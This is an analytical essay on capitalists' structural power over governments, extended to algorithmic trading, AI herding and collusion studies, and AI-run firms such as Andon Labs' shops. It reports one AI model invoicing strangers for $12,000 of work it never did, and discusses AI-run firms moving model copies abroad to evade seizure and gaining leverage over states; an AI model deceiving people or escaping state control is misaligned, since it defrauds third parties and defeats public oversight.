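Dowding allows that capitalists may be powerful as well as lucky. He distinguishes the two by whether capitalists can respond when somebody challenges their interests. He also warns against the "blame fallacy" of assuming that if some people are powerless, others must be stopping them. In his view, the residents of Gary needed pollution controls throughout the United States, so that no town would lose jobs by acting alone. Getting them was a collective action problem, which could exist even if US Steel did nothing.

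The third step is the weakest. Dowding himself says that politicians may avoid harming business partly because they fear businessmen would intervene. A politician with this fear is responding to something businessmen can do, and on Morriss's view an unused ability is still power.

Barry rejected Dowding's use of his definitions, and his reply is the hardest to answer. Barry (2002), in *Capitalists Rule Ok?*, argues that if an account of power gives voters power over politicians and consumers power over producers, it must also give owners of capital power over governments. A shopper who stops buying stale bread wants better bread and has no plan to discipline the baker. She has not consulted other shoppers, and the loss of her custom alone would hardly matter. Yet the baker throws out his stale loaves because he expects customers like her to leave. Ministers who drop a tax because they expect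 investors to leave are in much the same position, so anyone who denies that investors have power must also deny that shoppers do, or find a relevant difference between them.

The shopper does not intend to control the baker, and the investor does not intend to control the minister, so intention cannot distinguish the two cases. In a later exchange, Barry (2003) notes in *Capitalists Rule. OK?* that Dowding accepts that voters collectively have power over governments, though Barry considers this the most tenuous of the three cases. Dowding titled a 2021 reply to his critics *Individually lucky, collectively powerful*, which suggests that his and Barry's positions were closer by then than their first exchange implied.

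Lukes and Haglund object that luck explains nothing. A lottery winner is lucky once, but if outcomes match the interests of the same group year after year, we want to know why. They point to the Nordic countries, where political choices have left capitalists with less power than elsewhere. Their objection is less damaging than Barry's reply, because Dowding does explain the pattern by the short time horizons of elected governments, and "luck" is only his name for the result. But the name could discourage people from asking whether different laws would make capitalists less lucky.

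### Four cases

The definitions are easier to compare on particular cases. In each of these, a government abandons a policy because of something outside it.

| Why the government retreats | Does the outcome depend on the supposed holder of power? | Could the holder do otherwise? | Whom does it serve? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drought ruins a bad farm policy | Yes | No | Perhaps traders with grain to sell | The government, for the policy |
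| A thousand small investors leave | On the group, but on no single member | Each could stay, at a cost | Investors, if the government repeals its tax | Hardly any investor alone |
| Officials fear that an owner will leave | On what officials believe about him | Yes, he could reassure them if he knew | The owner | The officials, and the owner once he knows |
| A fund's contracts force it to sell bonds | Yes, if the fund is large enough | Only before signing | Often buyers who get a bargain | Those who agreed to or permitted the contracts |

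Suppose a government orders farmers to replace drought-resistant millet with cotton, then reverses the order when a drought kills the cotton. None of these definitions counts this as a case of power, because the weather makes no choices and has no interests. To a minister, Lindblom's market can look like the drought, because it punishes reform automatically. But Jaarte points out in *Capital Flight and Domination by Diffuse Collectives* that harm from uncoordinated human actions is avoidable in a way that a natural disaster is not. For example, a parliament can change the rules under which people own and move capital.

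Suppose a thousand investors each own €50,000 of shop property in a country that has just introduced a property tax, and each sells for private reasons. If they are selling to pay for a wedding or to retire, they would have sold anyway, and repealing the tax would not keep them. They then have no power over the tax, even if the sales alarm a minister into repealing it. If they are each selling because the tax has cut their returns, repeal would make a difference, and together they have an influence that none of them intended. A single investor who stayed would keep only 0.1% of the group's money in the country.

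Jaarte calls such a group a "diffuse collective". Its members have no common plan, but they are disposed to react in the same way. He imagines two chemical plants on opposite banks of a river. Either plant's waste would be harmless alone, but together they would poison the fish. Without consulting the other, each owner tells a fisherman downstream that the plant will dump its waste unless he pays $1,000 a month for its disposal. The fisherman has to pay one of them, although neither could have forced him to alone. Jaarte argues that the fisherman is no better off than if the owners had conspired.

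Jaarte extends a theory in which domination means being subject to someone else's unchecked power to interfere with your basic liberties. The theory's best-known defender, Philip Pettit, holds that only an agent can dominate. Jaarte's answer is convincing about the fisherman's position, but he also has to explain why a majority of voters does not dominate the minority. He replies that each member of the minority has the same voting power as each member of the majority. Capital is distributed much less equally, with the richest tenth of Americans owning 93% of stock market wealth. This adds to Barry's comparison, because a democrat can grant that voters and investors both have power over governments and object only to the investors' power.

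Whether the feared owner has power depends largely on whether he could leave. If the cannery could move at a profit, he has an ability he has never thought of using, and the council is right to take it seriously. Similarly, Jaarte's gentle giant lives beside an unprotected village and never hurts anyone, so he deserves no blame, but the villagers are still at his mercy.

If the cannery could not move, the council is reacting to its own mistake, and the owner has a reputation for power without the ability behind it. That changes if somebody tells him what the council fears, because he can then correct or encourage the mistake. Lukes and Haglund could then count his silence as power, since he could easily speak and we could hold him responsible for not doing so. Until then, "lucky" seems the better word for him.

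The forced seller is a fund like the pension-related funds that sold British government bonds in 2022. Suppose its sales are large enough to make a government withdraw a budget. The fund's managers cannot refuse to sell, and they sell at a loss. Lukes and Haglund think it would be odd to speak of power that works to its holder's overall disadvantage. The managers who borrowed the money, the trustees who approved it and the regulators who allowed it all had choices earlier. They may be responsible for a fragile market, but that does not mean any of them had power over the budget, because they could not choose which policy would set off the sales.

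But being unable to choose can sometimes be a strength. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that negotiators can gain strength by binding themselves. Suppose several large lenders sign contracts requiring them to sell a country's bonds whenever its deficit passes 5% of GDP, and send copies to the finance minister. He would have to take the contracts seriously, even if he might have dismissed a threat that the lenders would regret carrying out. The lenders would have exercised power when they signed, even though they would have no choice about selling when the deficit rose.

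### Structural power that firms use on purpose

Pepper Culpepper warns against assuming that structural power works only when nobody is trying to use it, as Dowding's contrast between luck and deliberate action can suggest. According to Kalaitzake, Culpepper rejects the view that structural power disciplines policymakers automatically, through unconscious market mechanisms, because that view implies that owners of capital almost always win. Culpepper expects future research to treat states and large firms as political actors, instead of showing how capitalism benefits every business in the same way.

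HSBC's business outside Britain gave it power over the British government, and its executives used that power on purpose when they refused the terms of the government's bank rescue.

Culpepper's warning means that a researcher who finds a structural cause for a government's retreat still has to ask whether firms exploited it and whether officials could have reduced their dependence on business. It does not imply that someone intends every retreat.

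### Constraint, benefit and power

Writers on business power often merge the claims that something constrains a government, that someone benefits from the constraint, and that someone holds power over the government. A government is constrained if a policy would cause a loss it cannot accept. France was running out of foreign exchange reserves in 1983, which limited Mitterrand's choices whether the cause was hostile investors or too many imports.

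The people who benefit from a constraint on government may not be those whose actions produced it. In 2022, investors selling government bonds helped force Liz Truss to restore a rise in corporation tax, which did not benefit British companies in general. A grain trader can profit from a drought without any influence over the ministry of agriculture. Evidence that business gained from a policy is therefore a reason to investigate whether business had power over the government, but not proof that it did.

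To show that someone holds power over a government, we have to identify a person or group who could have made a different choice that would have changed what the government could safely do. Barry's example of the shoppers suggests that they need not have meant to influence anyone, or even have acted together. The government doesn't have to feel constrained at the time either. For example, an owner who is content with today's taxes may be able to block an increase that nobody has proposed yet.

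## When software allocates capital

Investors can have power over a government without intending to influence it, so it may matter little to a finance minister whether a person or a program decided to sell her country's bonds. Automation could still change how quickly money leaves, how many investors leave at once, and whether officials can persuade any of them to stay.

### What software decides

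*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) distinguishes older trading algorithms, which carried out human decisions, from newer systems that make the decisions themselves. If a fund manager decides to sell €100 million of Italian bonds, an older algorithm splits the order into hundreds of small sales so that the price falls less. Without it she would get a worse price, but she would still sell the bonds.

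Much of the automated trading in currencies and government bonds has little to do with where savings end up. In *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020), a committee of central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements estimated that execution algorithms handled 10–20% of currency trading for immediate delivery. Harkrader and Puglia, in *Principal Trading Firm Activity in Treasury Cash Markets* (2020), found that firms trading with their own money, mostly through high-speed software, accounted for about three-fifths of trading on the electronic platforms that connect dealers in American government bonds. These firms usually hold few bonds overnight, so the Treasury does not rely on them to finance a deficit. Both shares may have risen since 2020.

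In consumer credit, software often decides who gets a loan. Upstart, an American lending platform, says more than 90% of the loans made through it in 2025 needed no human intervention. If a state caps interest rates below what a lender needs to cover expected defaults, such software will turn down riskier borrowers there, although the lender's managers set the rule it follows.

Index funds handle far more money. An index fund buys all the securities on a published list, or a representative sample of them, instead of choosing among them. The Investment Company Institute's *Active and Index Investing, June 2026* (2026) puts the assets of American index funds at $21.88 trillion, against $18.83 trillion for actively managed ones. But the institute, the funds' trade association, reports in *US-Registered Investment Companies* (2026) that index funds specializing in American shares own only 19%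 of the American stock market. Most shares belong to other investors, such as pension funds, hedge funds and individuals.

A few services now let AI agents choose investments. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) says that agents built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, already manage real money on RockAlpha and Composer. Reliable totals are hard to find. In June 2026 Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about "herding behavior" and correlated trading by such agents.

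Managers still make most decisions about factories, mines and data centres, the kind of investment Lindblom wrote about. Automation has gone furthest in trading shares and bonds that already exist.

### From a new tax to a sale

Suppose a pension fund lets software divide $50 billion among company shares in 20 countries. The fund has 4%, or $2 billion, in a country whose companies earn $7 a year for every $100 of share price. That country's government announces a higher tax on profits. Share prices fall by 3% that afternoon, and forecasters cut their estimates of after-tax profits by 6%.

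The software now forecasts earnings of 6.58 on a price of 97, a return of about 6.8% instead of 7%. Its rules therefore reduce the country's share of the fund from 4% to 3%, which means selling about $440 million. If share prices had fallen by 6% at once, the expected return would still be 7%, and the software would not have sold.

If other funds do the same, the currency may weaken and companies may have to pay more to raise money. The finance ministry notices, and before the next budget an adviser estimates how investors' software will respond to each proposal. The minister then drops the one that would trigger the most selling. This is an anticipated reaction, and the public may never learn that she considered the proposal.

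In this sequence, software replaces the fund manager who would once have read the budget and decided what to do. People still chose the software's goal, data and limits, and they can usually override it. But Lindblom's and Block's arguments require only that investors respond to expected returns, not that they think about politics, and software can respond to returns just as well.

Software may, however, respond to more policies than people did. Layna Mosley found that investors in rich countries watched inflation and the deficit but ignored most other policies, because studying them cost more than it could save. A language model can read a country's labour law for a few dollars. If this makes investors price in every new regulation, rich countries will lose some of the policy freedom Mosley described. But if Danish labour law does not affect whether Denmark repays its debts, accurate software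 should give that law no weight.

### Selling in seconds

Software can start selling government bonds before a minister has finished her budget speech. This is a modest change, because bondholders could already sell within minutes, and higher yields cost a government money only as it borrows again. On 15 October 2014 the yield on ten-year American government bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and recovered within 12 minutes, and regulators found no single cause. The Treasury had little reason to worry about a price that lasted a few minutes.

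Fast trading is more dangerous when falling prices force other investors to sell, as happened to British pension funds in 2022, because officials have less time to arrange support. Regulators can slow trading down. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, describes circuit breakers, which halt trading during extreme swings and give investors time to absorb the news. Circuit breakers are easier to apply to shares on an exchange than to government bonds, which mostly trade through dealers.

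A fast reaction also gives a government an early warning. The government can then withdraw a plan within days, before any firm has cancelled a plant. Each retreat does the government less harm, so governments may retreat more often.

### Whether AI traders follow the crowd

Investors herd when they ignore their own information and copy other investors. If AI agents herd more than people do, a few early sales of a government's debt could drive away many of its lenders. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026) tests whether they do by repeating, with AI agents, an experiment on financial professionals that other researchers published in 2009.

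In the experiment, an asset starts at a price of 50 and may turn out to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees earlier trades and says whether they would buy, sell or do nothing. Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with 32 AI agents and averaged the agents' answers across four language models. When everyone knew that the asset's value had changed, the best strategy was always to follow the private signal. People did so in 46% of decisions and the AI agents in 61%. Among the models, the rate ranged from 37% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 98% for Llama 3.

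In another version, the value changed only 15% of the time. Traders with signals knew that the people trading before them were probably informed too, but the market maker who set the price did not. The price therefore lagged behind what the trades revealed, and copying the crowd could be profitable. People herded in about 6% of decisions, but the AI agents never did, because they neglected the earlier trades. In one round, after four purchases and one sale, the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated that the asset was worth 30 if its own signal was bad, and chose to sell. Given the earlier trades, the asset was worth 83 even with a bad signal, so Claude should have bought.

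The agents herded in 47% of cases when Hansen and Lee prompted them to make optimal decisions. A professional investor would presumably also tell an agent to maximize profit, so 47% may be a better guide to practice than zero. The agents also made the strange mistake of trading against their signal a quarter of the time when red meant good news and green meant bad news. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Hansen and Lee caution that later ones may behave differently.

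AI agents may sell together even if they show little herding. Each trader in the experiment had a separate signal, whereas all investors read the same government budget. Agents built on the same model may interpret that budget in the same way and reach the same decision without copying one another.

Suppose 100 funds estimate the chance that a new budget will lead to default, and each estimate is typically wrong by 2 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the average of the estimates is typically wrong by 0.2 points. If the correlation between any two funds' errors is 0.5, the average is typically wrong by about 1.4 points. By correlating their errors, shared models would make investors more likely both to punish a harmless budget and to overlook a dangerous one.

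Two simulations suggest that agreement among AI traders can be harmless when they are right. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models usually traded near an asset's true value in markets where people tend to create bubbles, although the models ended with more similar portfolios than people did. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices moved closer to true value as AI agents replaced "noise traders", but this was an easy improvement because noise traders' orders do not depend on what the asset is worth.

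These experiments include no finance minister, election or public debt. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that no experiment has tested whether AI agents copy one another more in a crisis, which is what a government would most like to know. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) states that its simulations are not forecasts of real crises.

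### Cooperation without agreement

Software that only compares returns cannot stage a coordinated investment strike, because it will not give up a profitable investment to change a policy. But trading software can learn to hold back for a shared benefit. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market with two traders who knew an asset's value. Each used Q-learning, in which an algorithm keeps a score for every action, tries actions at random at first and gradually settles on those with the highest scores.

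A trader who knows that an asset is underpriced makes more per share by buying slowly, because heavy buying pushes up the price. Two such traders would earn more if both held back, but each is tempted to buy more while the other waits. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated sessions with little random trading, in which trading algorithms learned to hold back and made profits about 10% above the competitive level. If the price strayed too far, both algorithms traded aggressively for about two periods, which reduced both their profits, and then held back again. When the researchers hid the previous price, the algorithms could no longer detect cheating, and the extra profit disappeared.

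When there was a lot of random trading, the algorithms also earned extra profits, but because of a learning error. If an aggressive trade lost badly by chance, the algorithm gave it a low score and stopped trying it, so it never corrected the score. Both algorithms became too cautious, which raised their profits. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

They describe their work as a proof of concept, and they gave both traders the same algorithm with identical settings, which makes collusion easier. In the Bloomberg Law column *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the paper's abstract rules out any "agreement, communication, or intent". His objection is to the word "collusion", and the other traders lose the same money whatever the behavior is called.

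The study gives little reason to fear that algorithms will learn to punish governments. The trading algorithms earned their extra profits at other investors' expense, by reacting less to their information. If the same thing happened in bond markets, bad news about a budget might move prices less. The algorithms also needed about 20 million to 50 billion trading periods to settle on a strategy. One budget a year gives them far too few chances to learn by trial and error that selling a government's bonds changes its policy. An agent built on a language model might learn this from reading about Liz Truss, but the study did not test that.

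### Rules and the people behind them

A human lender who threatens to leave may be bluffing, but software will sell whenever the conditions in its rule are met. An investor may gain power by giving up the choice of whether to sell, like the lenders in Schelling's argument who bind themselves by contract. This works only if officials know the rule and believe that nobody will change it.

The World Government Bond Index, which many bond funds follow, removes a country once both S&P and Moody's rate it as junk. In early 2020 Moody's was the only large agency still rating South Africa above junk. That February the finance minister proposed cutting planned public-sector pay by about 160 billion rand over three years. He may have been influenced by fear of losing the country's place in the index, but the rapid growth of its debt would also have influenced him. Moody's downgraded South Africa in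 March anyway, and funds following the index had to sell its bonds even if their managers thought they were underpriced.

Yet even this rule left room for human judgement. The index provider postponed its usual end-of-month changes because markets were in turmoil, so South Africa stayed in the index until the end of April. A government can also use a published rule to work out how to avoid triggering a sale. If software sells when the deficit passes 5% of GDP, a minister can stop at 4.9% or move some spending off the books. A system that learns its own strategy from data is harder to evade in this way, but it is also harder to comply with because officials cannot read its criteria.

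Governments have sometimes stopped lenders from pulling out by bringing a few of them together. In 2009 Western banks owned much of the banking system in central and eastern Europe, and each had reason to withdraw if the others did. Under the Vienna Initiative, officials from governments and international institutions got 17 banking groups to promise to keep supporting their subsidiaries in five countries. When software allocates capital by following its own forecasts, its owner can make such a promise only by overriding it. The owner can still worry about looking unpatriotic, as Block thought firms did in wartime.

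A government therefore loses the most bargaining power to automation where it used to negotiate with a few bankers. It had little to lose in bond and currency markets, since Mitterrand could not have telephoned everyone who was selling francs in 1983. The government also gains something when software replaces people who might hold a grudge. A program that follows returns will buy again as soon as the price is right, even if the same party is still in power.

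### Funds that cannot leave

The largest automated investors are much less free to sell a company's shares than the fund managers they replaced. *Exit, Control, and Politics* (Braun 2022) argues that big asset managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard have largely given up that option. Their index funds must hold what the index contains, and their stakes are so large that selling one would sharply lower the share price. American equity mutual funds replaced about 70% of their portfolios each year in the late 1980s, but only about 30% in the early 2020s.

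In exchange, these managers gained votes. BlackRock and Vanguard together often hold close to 20% of a large American company. Braun thinks voting power is greater than the power to sell, but also easier to attack, because the votes are public. Since 2017 BlackRock had supported 87% of environmental and social proposals from shareholders in Europe and opposed 84% of those in North America, a difference Braun attributes to politics.

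Braun writes about investors' power over companies, and a similar argument applies to governments, except that bondholders gain no votes. Suppose an index fund has 50 to invest in an index of government bonds worth 1,000, of which one country issued 100. The fund holds 5 worth of that country's bonds. If the country borrows another 100 and prices stay the same, its share of the index rises from 10% to about 18%, and the fund has to hold about 9. The fund must buy more of the country's bonds because the country borrowed more, whereas investors who worry about debt would do the opposite.

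Index fund clients can still pull their money out of a country. Someone who wants to stop investing in Brazil can sell a fund that tracks Brazilian shares in a single trade, which is easier than selling shares in 50 companies separately. Active managers can pull out too, and they still hold 62% of the assets in American bond funds, according to the Investment Company Institute. The growth of index funds removes some of the investors who might sell in response to a particular policy, but the remaining investors who might do so may be enough to set the price.

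The companies that run index funds can also use instrumental power. Coates's *Political Freedom and Economic Constraints* (2024) describes a "problem of twelve", in which a few index and private equity firms gain great economic and political influence. The five largest American fund companies managed 58% of fund assets at the end of 2025, up from 35% in 2005. Braun reports that BlackRock has lobbied persistently for loose monetary policy, which raises asset prices and therefore BlackRock's fees.

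### Who writes the index

An index fund has to follow its index, so the company that compiles the index can remove a country from every fund that tracks it. Petry, Fichtner and Heemskerk argue in *Steering capital* (2021) that this gives index providers growing private authority over states as well as companies. MSCI, whose indexes many international share funds follow, sorts countries into developed, emerging and frontier markets, mainly by market size and how easily foreigners can trade and take their money out.

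In January 2026 MSCI complained that investors could not tell who owned many Indonesian shares, and warned that it might demote the country to a frontier market. Share prices fell by more than 7% the next day. Within days, Indonesian regulators promised to raise the proportion of a company's shares that must trade freely from 7.5% to 15%, and the heads of the stock exchange and the financial regulator resigned. But the dispute was over a market rule that investors had also complained about, and MSCI's criteria do not cover minimum wages or most taxes.

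Governments can also defy an index provider. After Malaysia imposed capital controls in 1998, MSCI dropped it from its main indexes. Malaysia kept many of the controls anyway, and MSCI readmitted it in 2000.

Reclassifying a country in a stock index can move money even when the change has nothing to do with bad policy. MSCI promoted Israel from emerging to developed market in 2010. Israel had made up about 3% of the emerging-market index but less than 1% of the developed-market one, so funds that followed the emerging-market index sold more Israeli shares than developed-market funds bought. A government could mistake such an outflow for investors' judgement of its budget. *International Asset Allocations and Capital Flows* (Raddatz, Schmukler and Williams, 2017) uses this case to show how an index can drive investment.

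Index providers depend on countries too, because an index that leaves out a large market is less useful to investors. For years, talks about adding Indian government bonds to the main international indexes stalled partly because India would not exempt foreign holders from tax. India lifted its limits on foreign ownership of some bonds in 2020, and JPMorgan began adding those bonds to its emerging-market index in June 2024, even though India had not granted the tax exemption.

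## Whether firms run by AI could hold leverage over states

People still decide whether to build a factory or keep a business open, even where software trades the shares. In an AI-run firm, AI systems would make those decisions too, whoever legally owned it. Investors can have power over a government without intending to, so such a firm could have it without political aims, but it would have to run something the government could not do without.

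### AI agents as shopkeepers

The best-known experiments involve Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses. In 2025 it helped Anthropic open a shop in Anthropic's office, run by a version of Claude named Claudius. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money at first, that employees talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that Claudius kept charging $3 for a Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that staff could take one for free from the fridge beside it. The Decoder, citing Anthropic, reports that the business became profitable with newer models and more elaborate software.

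Shops that serve the public have done worse. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market in San Francisco and gave $100,000 to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, with instructions to make a profit. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that Luna was down $62,000 after four months. Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff, so it had to close. Luna eventually dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that somebody first had to remind it of its lateness policy.

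Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm through Mona, an agent that uses Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the café took in $5,700 in about its first month and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. The spending included setup costs and 3,000 rubber gloves. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café earned.

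In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), a startup gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They earned nothing and together lost nearly $3,200, mostly on the cost of running the models. The lack of revenue is weak evidence, because three days is too short for most honest businesses to find customers. More worryingly, one model invoiced strangers for over $12,000 of work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs then voided the invoices.

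AI developers report much more automation inside their own companies. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) quotes a March 2025 forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's own merged code. In September it added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. Writing a company's code is also very different from deciding what the company should invest in.

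No autonomous firm operates at a scale that could worry a government. Even Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an AI agent called Luna, is only partly run by AI. The startup Andon Labs chose the city, signed the lease and put up the money. It also helped with permits and formally employs the staff, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the startup's founders want to learn what AI cannot yet manage and have no plans for a chain of shops. One of them, Lukas Petersson, told *The New York Times* that the experiment shows businesses shouldn't give AI full control.

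### Five premises

The case that AI-run firms could one day have structural power rests on five premises:

1. The state depends on the firms' output, taxes or services.
2. The firms' decisions respond to policy.
3. The firms can move or stop at a cost they can bear.
4. Officials foresee this.
5. The state can neither replace the firms nor seize them.

If all five conditions hold, officials will drop or soften policies that would drive the firms away, even though no firm has lobbied or meant to influence them. This is Lindblom's argument applied to firms run by AI. The argument also requires the expected loss to be larger than the policy's benefit, so a state that depends only slightly on such firms will make only small concessions.

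The first premise is false today, but it could become true without any government choosing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect AI systems to become better and faster than people at decisions about investment and supply. Owners who insisted on close human supervision would then lose business to owners who did not. This is a forecast, and the AI-run café that bought 3,000 gloves for a handful of staff does not support it so far.

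A state could also depend on fewer suppliers than it appears to. If fifty AI-run firms all use the same model, its developer could stop all fifty at once, and having many firms to choose from would not protect the state.

A program that maximizes profit after tax would satisfy the second premise. Claudius might not have satisfied it, since an agent that ignores free drinks next to the ones it sells may also ignore a tax. A government has little to fear from a firm that keeps investing until its money runs out. But owners and creditors would replace such an agent, so the agents that stayed in business would tend to be those that took taxes into account.

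Whether the third premise holds depends on what the firm does. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that the top openly available models take up about one terabyte. A ten-gigabit connection can send that abroad in under a quarter of an hour. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips to train a leading model, but a few chips are enough to run a copy. An AI-run consultancy could therefore leave almost overnight if it could rent computers elsewhere. A consultancy with millions of clients would need far more computers, and an AI-run mining company would have the same sunk costs as any other mining company. A firm could also threaten to close down altogether, but a firm that exists only to make a profit would not do so over a tax that left it profitable.

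Officials cannot foresee a withdrawal if they don't know how much they depend on the firm. Stix and colleagues warn that developers may keep their most advanced systems for internal use, which could let them accumulate power without outsiders detecting it. Officials would not adjust their policies in anticipation of such power, because they would discover it only when they lost something. But AI management could be easier to predict than human management. A finance ministry with a copy of the model that runs a firm could ask it a thousand times what it would do about a higher tax. The answers would help only if the model behaved the same way in tests as it does when running the firm.

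### What a government could seize

The fifth premise looks weak at first, because data centres cannot move. Barnett points out that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, which makes it easier to track. That should also make it easier to seize, at least for the countries where the data centres are.

A government that seized a data centre would get chips and a power supply. The firm might still have copies of its model abroad, and its contracts and customers could move there too. The chips would also become outdated within a few years, much as a seized factory does when its parent company stops sending new designs. Seizure would work much better if the government also got a working copy of the AI system that ran the business. The government could then keep the firm's management, whereas human engineers can resign or emigrate. But the seizure would lead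 owners elsewhere to build their next data centres in other countries.

Such firms become harder to replace the longer a country relies on them. Barnett rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, but thinks governments could reverse the political influence of AI companies. These ratings are judgements, and they concern restraints on AI development, not taxes, but they fit the difference between structural and instrumental power. A legislature can restrict lobbying with one law, but training people to do work that only AI has done for a decade may take years.

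### A state with 40% of its revenue from AI-run firms

Large employers have traditionally had power over governments because they could threaten to cut jobs, but AI-run firms may have few jobs to cut. Luna, for example, has three human workers. If such firms became large while employing hardly anyone, they would have less influence through employment but could gain more through the taxes they pay and the services they provide.

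Suppose a state collects 100 a year, 40 of it from a 20% tax on the profits of AI-run firms, and is considering raising the rate to 25%. A second state also collects 100, but only 4 of it comes from such firms.

| Share of the firms' profits that leaves | Revenue of the state that relied on them for 40 | Revenue of the state that relied on them for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 101 |
| A fifth | 100 | 100 |
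| Half | 85 | 98.5 |
| All | 60 | 96 |

Both states gain if less than a fifth of the profits leaves and lose if more does, so greater dependence makes a failed tax rise much more expensive but no more likely. The second state can try the higher rate and reverse it if it loses revenue. The first could lose 15% of its revenue before it learned that the rise had failed, and would have to raise all its other taxes by a quarter to replace the money. Its finance minister has good reason not to experiment, even if she thinks the firms would probably stay.

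If the firms employ 1% of the workforce and half of them leave, at most 0.5% of workers directly lose their jobs. Most voters would notice only when the government cut pensions or dismissed teachers to cover the gap in its budget, and they might well blame the government. Employment would still matter, but the jobs at risk would mostly be in the public sector.

An oil-dependent state with the same 40% has much less to fear from a company that threatens to leave, because the oil stays where it is. Once foreign companies had drilled the wells, governments could demand better terms or take over. Saudi Arabia completed its purchase of Aramco, the company that produced its oil, in 1980. An oil state still depends on the world price and on foreign buyers. The state in the example has data centres, perhaps cheap electricity, and whatever customers live there, but nothing equivalent to an oil field.

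### States that need their citizens less

Oil states also matter to the debate about AI for a reason that concerns citizens more than companies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need them. Besides voting, citizens pay taxes, staff government offices and serve in the army. A government that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. If AI systems did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, those reasons would weaken, even if elections continued.

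The main historical comparison is the "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. In this account, citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the government can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders, and AI could weaken this restraint by replacing them with automated surveillance and weapons that would not refuse.

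Political scientists disagree about how far oil weakens democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found a strong link between oil exports and authoritarian rule. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil became an obstacle to democracy only after the 1970s, when governments took over oil income that foreign companies had controlled. If they are right, the danger to citizens comes from money that reaches the government, so AI-run firms that paid hardly any tax would not free the state from depending on its taxpayers.

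Norway, the usual counterexample, was already a stable democracy when it found its first large oil field, Ekofisk, in 1969, and it remained one. This suggests that a state that already has strong elections may keep serving its citizens after it stops needing their money. Pensioners are further evidence. They do little paid work and no military service, yet few parties dare to cut their pensions, because they vote.

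Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still needed Norwegians as workers, soldiers and civil servants, and that the security of a vote depends on the people who count it and enforce the result. No state has ever been able to replace its citizens in all these roles at once, so neither view has really been tested. Their argument seems stronger as a warning about countries with weak elections than as a prediction about Norway.

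Another objection is that AI systems might serve ordinary people. If everyone had an assistant that reliably followed their instructions, citizens could use it to monitor officials and organize against them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because competition between firms and states could still push society in a direction few people want, even if each system does what its user asks.

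A state that gets 40% of its revenue from AI-run firms could become less dependent on its citizens and more dependent on those firms. An oil state that owns its wells also becomes less dependent on its citizens, but not more dependent on firms.

### Who would hold the power

If people own the shares of an AI-run firm, they may seem to hold whatever power it has, because they could dismiss the AI system, or overrule it and keep a plant open. On Peter Morriss's account, an ability is still power even if nobody uses it, so shareholders would keep this power for as long as they could really intervene. But if every intervention cost them money and their competitors never intervened, they might not be able to afford to use their right to intervene.

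A minister who drops a tax faces much the same loss whether humans or AI run the firm. But human owners give her more options, because the government of the country where they live can tax their dividends wherever the firm moves and can appeal to them as citizens.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. The proposal is based on what the systems do, such as deciding on loans with little human involvement, and does not claim that they are persons. The description seems premature for a loan program that a bank can switch off. It would better fit an AI-run firm whose decisions no owner or creditor could change.

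### Companies without human members

A firm needs a legal identity to own property and enforce contracts, and only states can grant one. States could therefore refuse to recognize a company that no human controls. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that American law may already allow such companies. Someone sets up a limited liability company, writes an agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraws as its only member, which leaves the program in control of the company even though the program is not a legal person.

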